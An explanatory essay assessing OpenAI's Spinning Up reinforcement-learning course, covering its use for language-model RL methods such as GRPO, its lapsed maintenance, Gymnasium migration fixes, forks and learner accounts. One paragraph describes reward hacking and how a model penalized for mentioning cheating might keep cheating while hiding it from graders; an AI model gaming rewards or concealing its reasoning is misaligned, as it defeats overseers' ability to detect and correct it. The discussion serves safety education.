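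### The corrections, and how much they help

Liu and colleagues' fix, *Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions, which leaves PPO's objective with the group mean as the baseline. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) counts the missing KL penalty as a third change. DAPO, another variant from 2025, instead discards groups in which every answer has the same reward, because they would take up part of the batch without providing a training signal.

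In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing without limit and made wrong answers much shorter, without hurting performance on five mathematics benchmarks. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the change makes gradient estimates noisier. Larger groups reduce some of GRPO's bias without this change. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the error from using a finite group falls roughly in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group, so doubling G roughly halves the error. But larger groups don't remove the unequal weighting of prompts, which is strongest when groups are large.

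Dividing by the standard deviation may not matter much in practice. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and all three performed similarly. They chose the batch version, which Spinning Up also uses, because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis. Their model had 8 billion parameters and trained on mathematics, so the result may not hold for tasks with a wider mix of difficulty. The case for correcting the length bias is stronger, because wrong answers got shorter in experiments that removed its cause.

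Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, including verl, because the code didn't follow the correct formula. Spinning Up's code also averages its loss over steps, but every epoch has the same number of steps, so making an episode longer doesn't dilute its penalty.

### Sorting the package

| Part of the course | Use in training language models |
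|---|---|
| Policy gradient and the lemma | direct |
| State baselines | direct; GRPO estimates them from a group |
| Probability ratios and clipping | direct, with changes to the clipping |
| KL divergence | direct, often with a fixed reference model |
| Value networks and GAE | needed for PPO, not for GRPO |
| TRPO's conjugate gradient and line search | little |
| Entropy, from the SAC chapter | the idea, not the algorithm |
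| DDPG and TD3 | little |
| MuJoCo tasks | little |

The simplest material has lasted best. Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO's clipped loss with two newer ones and chose CISPO, whose gradient for each token is

min(ratio, cap) × Â × ∇log π

This is VPG's gradient with an extra weight. PPO ignores a token once its ratio has passed the limit in the favourable direction, while CISPO still learns from it but limits its influence. Both newer losses reached substantially higher performance than DAPO's. A student who understands why the ratio is there, and hasn't just memorized PPO's formula, can follow this change in a few minutes.

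DDPG and TD3 transfer badly because they require continuous actions, and a language model's tokens are discrete. Their replay buffers are also of limited use. Khatri and colleagues train on answers written by an older version of the policy, but they got the best results when training ran at most eight updates ahead of generation, whereas Spinning Up's DDPG may draw on experience from hundreds of thousands of steps earlier.

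Verma's view that the classics are necessary but not sufficient seems right for anyone who wants to change the training method or find out why it fails. Liu and colleagues, for example, found GRPO's biases by going back to the policy gradient and checking which terms belonged there. Someone who only wants to run an existing GRPO program on a set of math problems could read the chapter on policy gradients and the PPO page, and skip TRPO and all the off-policy algorithms without much loss.

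### What a learner has to find elsewhere

Spinning Up has no code for a reward model, and its networks are too small and simple for text. Its advice on fair comparisons still applies, but a learner also has to know how sensitive a pretrained model is to the wording around a question. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 26.5% with its standard prompt format and 38.2% with the bare question. After RL, their version scored 51.4%, so a researcher could report a gain of 25 points or 13, depending on the starting score.

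The pretrained model also limits what RL can achieve. With the same RL method, a small Llama model's score rose from 3.3% to only 6.8%, while a version with extra pretraining on mathematics reached 20.7%. Spinning Up doesn't prepare students for this, because its agents all start with random parameters.

Training at a larger scale causes other problems. VPG collects 4,000 actions per epoch on an ordinary computer. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, one batch has 48 prompts with 16 answers each, and those 768 answers can contain up to 11 million tokens. Some GPUs generate text while others update the model. The generators receive new parameters as soon as these are ready, so a single answer may contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The two groups of GPUs also run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences corrupt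 the ratio in PPO's objective without causing an error message. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling on its success rate rose from 52% to 61%. The course's exercise on a silent bug in DDPG, rather than the algorithm itself, is good training for this kind of fault.

Reward hacking is the course's most serious omission for a safety researcher. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI recommends that developers prevent it during RL by avoiding rewarding hacks, using both AI agents and people to clean up the training tasks, and adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. It also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. If a grader lowered the reward whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, the policy gradient would make such reasoning less likely, and the model might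 go on cheating without writing it down. A student can work out that danger from the course's third chapter, but would have to look elsewhere for ways to detect it.

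## How it is used since OpenAI stopped developing it

In the launch post, OpenAI promised to deal quickly with bugs and installation problems for three weeks, review the package in April 2019, and publish any changes it made while teaching its Scholars and Fellows. It kept the first two promises. The support history in the documentation mentions no changes from either programme, so there may have been nothing to publish.

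OpenAI says the review found that users wanted three things: code for libraries other than TensorFlow 1, more tasks that ran on open-source software, and more algorithms, especially DQN. Several people had already written their own PyTorch versions, so OpenAI prioritized the first request and released a PyTorch update in January 2020. It then put the package into "maintenance mode", with no major updates planned. If it does release another major update, it will address the other two requests next. OpenAI also promises to fix any "breaking bugs" so that people can keep using the course to study deep RL.

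### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

The code is on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an *issue* or propose a correction by submitting a *pull request*, which OpenAI can then merge into the code. Ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source projects, listed 216 open issues in early 2024 and 245 by April 2025.

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / spinningup issue stats* covers a sample of 67 issues and 33 pull requests from the repository. OpenAI had merged none of the 33 pull requests. They averaged less than half a comment each, and the closed ones had been open for eight months on average. OpenAI may have merged others outside the sample, but these figures don't suggest that anyone was regularly maintaining the code.

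Ecosyste.ms lists 5 August 2024 as the date of the last upload to the repository, but it doesn't show what changed, so the upload may not have been a repair. A later listing, SourcePulse's *spinningup*, puts the last change two years before and rates the project "Inactive". It also reports no new issues, pull requests or stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in 30 days. Those zeros are hard to believe, because the repository had gained about 1,200 stars since April 2025, and the data may have been missing. Achiam's downloadable manual is still dated 7 February 2020.

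OpenAI said it would make repairs so that people could continue studying with the package. Judged by that purpose, it has not done what it said it would, because a beginner who follows the official instructions on a new computer will probably not get the package to run. OpenAI could argue that it has broken no promise, since the programs should still run with the old software they require, but that would be a narrow reading. It also hasn't archived the repository, which would have shown visitors that no more repairs were coming, and its front page still has a notice to expect "bug fixes and minor updates".

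### What breaks on a current computer

OpenAI's *Installation* tells students to create an environment with Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security fixes in December 2021. Python 3.8 or later won't work, because the package requires a version of TensorFlow below 2.0, and Google never released one for those versions of Python. This affects even students who only want the PyTorch programs.

One solution is to keep the old software in a *container*, a set of programs sealed off from the rest of the computer, so the student can run the course as OpenAI wrote it. The other is to update the code, which teaches more but means dealing with changes to Gym.

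Gym's successor is Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that the Farama Foundation now develops separately. According to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*, people had written many tutorials for version 21 of Gym, and version 26 introduced a large breaking change. Spinning Up is older than both versions. The table shows the main lines that a student has to change in the PyTorch version of OpenAI's PPO program.

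| Purpose | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Load the library | `import gym` | `import gymnasium as gym` |
| Start an episode | `o, ep_ret, ep_len = env.reset(), 0, 0` | `(o, _), ep_ret, ep_len = env.reset(), 0, 0` |
| Take a step | `next_o, r, d, _ = env.step(a)` | `next_o, r, d, truncated, _ = env.step(a)` |
| Check the time limit | `timeout = ep_len == max_ep_len` | `timeout = truncated or ep_len == max_ep_len` |

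The program calls `reset` in two places to start an episode. In the old interface, `reset` returned only an observation, but it now also returns extra information. A step used to return four values and now returns five. If a student forgets either change, the program stops with an error message, so these mistakes are easy to find.

The last change is different, because a program without it can run normally and still be wrong. As Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* explains, the old interface had a single "done" signal, which couldn't distinguish a finished task from an expired time limit. Gymnasium has separate signals for the two, *terminated* and *truncated*. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives a one-line way to recover the old signal:

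`done = terminated or truncated`

A student who puts this line into Spinning Up's PPO will get a working program with an old flaw. The package's default limit is 1,000 steps, but the cart-pole task stops after 200, so PPO handles the cut-off as if the pole had fallen. Suppose the agent could balance the pole forever. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, an upright pole has a value of 100, but the program would give the last state before the cut-off a value of 1. With the version in the table, PPO adds the value network's discounted estimate for the next state, and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

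DDPG, TD3 and SAC need similar changes in the code that checks whether to reset the environment and in a second loop that runs the test episodes. Other parts of the package that use Gym, such as the command-line program that starts runs, also need updating.

The Farama Foundation also offers a compatibility wrapper that lets new programs use old environments. It doesn't help a student who wants to run Spinning Up, an old program, in a new environment.

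### MuJoCo is free now

Students no longer need a MuJoCo licence, which was once the main obstacle to doing most of the exercises. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in 2021, made it free for everyone, and released its source code the following year. OpenAI's installation page still includes the old instruction to get a licence.

The software that connects MuJoCo to Python is still an obstacle. Spinning Up uses mujoco-py, which has to be partly compiled on the student's computer, a step that often fails. In April 2020, a GitHub user called joehays reported such a failure in an environment named after the course, under the title *Yet another "Building wheel for mujoco-py ( ... error"*. Earlier reports of the problem hadn't helped him or her fix it. Gymnasium's current MuJoCo tasks use DeepMind's Python package instead, so a student who updates the code can avoid mujoco-py.

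Students also have to change the names of the tasks. OpenAI's two installation tests use LunarLander-v2, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and Walker2d-v2. Gymnasium has retired both, and the current versions are LunarLander-v3 and Walker2d-v5. A new version may have different physics or rewards, so students can't reliably compare their own PPO with OpenAI's benchmark. If a student's agent scores 1,800 on Walker2d-v5 and OpenAI's curve for the old task shows 1,230, the student can't tell how much of the difference comes from the code rather than the new version.

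### Ports and forks

OpenAI's documentation lists three community PyTorch versions of the algorithms: Kashif Rasul's Fired Up, Kai Arulkumaran's Spinning Up Basic and Misha Laskin's Torching Up. All three existed by February 2020, the latest date OpenAI gave the manual. They were useful mainly before OpenAI released its own PyTorch code.

*Fired Up*, by Rasul and Achiam, lists seven algorithms, the six in Spinning Up and DQN. It includes DQN, the algorithm users most wanted, and a PyTorch version of TRPO, which OpenAI never provided. In his essay, Achiam tells students to write DQN, and they can check their work against the version in *Fired Up*. Like Spinning Up, *Fired Up* uses networks without memory, and its commands closely resemble OpenAI's. Because it comes from the same period, it probably needs the same changes for Gymnasium.

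Laskin created Torching Up on 4 April 2019, the same month as OpenAI's review, and described it as a complement to the TensorFlow programs. The last upload was in December 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms.

A developer known as MoniGarr has made a more recent *fork*, or independently edited copy. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, MoniGarr describes spending a summer updating the package for Python 3.8 and later, PyTorch, Gymnasium and current versions of MuJoCo. MoniGarr also ran SAC on Ant-v5, the current version of the four-legged robot task, and put a demonstration of the trained agent online. MoniGarr calls the fork "fully modernized and operational", but this is the developer's own assessment, and the post also appeals to hiring managers and reviewers for the OpenAI Residency. A student who wants to use the fork should first run PPO and SAC on one or two tasks and check how it handles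 time limits.

### Who recommends it

Among safety career guides, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, from about 2022, recommends Spinning Up most clearly. Its author was then supporting students through the group Stanford AI Alignment. The guide has seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk to original experiments, and each takes at least 100 to 200 hours. At the fourth level, deep learning, it lists six resources on RL roughly in order of quality, with Spinning Up first.

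But RL is optional in the guide. At the fourth level, a learner can choose RL, language processing, computer vision or another subfield, so someone could complete the guide without opening Spinning Up. The next level is entirely about *transformers*, the type of neural network behind current language models, so completing the guide requires learning about them. OpenAI had told everyone who wanted to contribute to safety to study deep RL, and within about four years it was one choice among several in a guide for the same audience.

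The guide's author agrees with Achiam on method. He or she talked with researchers or engineers at most of the organizations doing experimental safety work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research. They all said that implementing recent papers efficiently was good practice and that being able to do it was a sign of a strong candidate. The author also warns that following the guide by oneself is extremely difficult, and advises learners to find a mentor and other people to work with. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion after its workshop.

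Other safety courses expect students to know RL, or teach it themselves. Ngo's *Alignment 201 curriculum* assumes that participants have taken courses on deep learning and RL, or have equivalent knowledge. Spinning Up could meet part of the RL requirement, but Ngo's introduction doesn't mention it. ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do technical safety work, has its own RL material. According to *ARENA 2.0*, the report on its second run, participants spent five days on prerequisites, eight on transformers and interpretability, and seven on RL.

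It is less clear which safety courses still recommend Spinning Up in 2025 and 2026. *Self study*, an online directory of alignment courses and reading lists, includes the *Levelling Up* guide, through which newcomers can still find Spinning Up. The best evidence of a recent recommendation comes from outside AI safety. WalkingLabs' *Appendix D*, part of a free book on RL, recommends Spinning Up or one alternative to readers who want to write code. The book still suggests the course even though it covers newer methods such as GRPO. For language-model alignment and RLHF, however, it points readers to a book by Nathan Lambert or a course by Ernest Ryu.

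Neither WalkingLabs nor the *Levelling Up* guide picks out particular chapters or exercises, but the documentation of verl, the fine-tuning library, refers readers to Spinning Up for the details of PPO. Many people may now use the course this way, as a reference for one algorithm at a time.

### What learners say about it

*Spinning Up in Deep RL: Getting Started* (2020) is a blog post by the kind of reader OpenAI had in mind, someone looking for a career in reducing existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). RL came up often in discussions of that subject, especially in work by OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI. The writer also thought deep RL might scale up to AGI without fundamentally new ideas, in which case studying how to align current RL systems would be a practical way to make progress. The writer held this view, which is close to OpenAI's own argument,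 before starting the course.

The writer had a background in machine learning but no practical experience with modern RL algorithms, and set aside a month. They spent about the first two days on installation and the introductory chapters, which were "a helpful review". PPO ran on the lunar lander task, but the writer couldn't watch the trained agent on a rented cloud computer without setting up a remote desktop. MuJoCo caused more trouble. Spinning Up didn't support version 2.0, then the latest, so the writer had to install version 1.5. This was only ten months after the PyTorch update, so the package was already falling behind.

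The writer planned to study the code for VPG, rewrite one or two other algorithms from scratch, and perhaps try inverse RL, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They expected everything to take longer than planned. The post covers only the beginning of the project, so it shows why they chose the course but not what they gained from it.

*Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes a longer attempt, by someone with a full-time job who began during the 2020 lockdown. The writer had heard two podcast episodes by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, one with Dario Amodei and the other with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler. They recommended reimplementing papers as a way to test whether AI research suits someone. Ziegler had spent six full-time weeks reading and implementing papers on deep RL, which led to a job at OpenAI.

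The writer worked about 15 hours a week for six months, or roughly 360 hours. That is about 50% more than Ziegler's six full-time weeks of preparation, which would be about 240 hours. The writer spent the first three months on prerequisites and only the last three on the main algorithms, and at the end was pleased with the progress but still "very much a beginner". The 360 hours are not excessive by the standard in a comment under the *Levelling Up* guide, which quotes DeepMind as telling candidates for research engineering jobs that it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

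This account and that of the LessWrong writer who got lost at the exercises and turned to textbooks suggest that OpenAI was right to call the course a middle step, and that preparing for it can take as long as the course itself. OpenAI lists the background that students need, but readers could badly underestimate the work if they take the launch post literally when it says the course is for "anyone".

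Experienced programmers had an easier time. *Minimal RL Implementations* (2020) says that Spinning Up had "significantly lowered the barrier to entry for new researchers", and praises the simple code, the list of papers and Achiam's advice on common mistakes. The post then presents minimal programs by its writer, who, like the people who made the three PyTorch ports, did what Achiam recommends and wrote the algorithms independently.

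These accounts come from people who got far enough in the course to write about it. Anyone who gave up because TensorFlow wouldn't install had little reason to publish a blog post.

### Did it bring people into AI safety?

The repository's star count rose from 9,399 in early 2024 to 10,831 in April 2025 and 12,051 in the later SourcePulse listing, so people were still discovering the course more than five years after its release. But starring a repository takes one click and doesn't show that someone read a chapter or finished an exercise. The total also rarely falls, because few people remove old stars.

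The 2,322 forks in April 2025 are slightly better evidence, since a person who copies the code may intend to change it, though many copies probably never changed. Neither figure includes people who only read the website, who may well be the majority now that the programs are so hard to install.

Achiam asks researchers to cite the course if they use it, and some research builds on its code, including a study of random seeds by Colas and his co-authors and the safety benchmark GUARD. This shows that the package was useful for research, including some safety research, but citations are a poor measure of how much people learned from the course. A researcher may cite Spinning Up for its explanation of PPO without having learned anything new from it, and a student who learned RL from the course and moved to interpretability may never have a reason to cite it.

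Learners' later careers would be the best evidence of the course's effect, but they are the least documented. In its reviews of the package and the workshop, OpenAI reported requests, attendance and comments, but not what participants did next. There seems to be no independent study of outcomes either. Ziegler went from implementing papers to a job at OpenAI, but he had probably finished his six weeks before the course existed, since OpenAI thanked him in the launch post for helping with the release. His experience therefore supports the method that Achiam recommends rather than the package.

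Even a list of safety researchers who had used Spinning Up wouldn't show what effect the course had. Both of the bloggers who took it up in 2020 were already interested in AI safety or AI research careers. Without a free course from OpenAI, they might have used Berkeley's lectures, with the same result. Measuring the course's effect would require comparing its readers with similar people who didn't use it.

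OpenAI could have fairly estimated whether the day of teaching at its 2019 workshop made any difference, because it had more than five times as many applicants as places. It could have chosen some of the participants by lottery from the suitable applicants, then asked both the winners and the losers two years later what they were working on.
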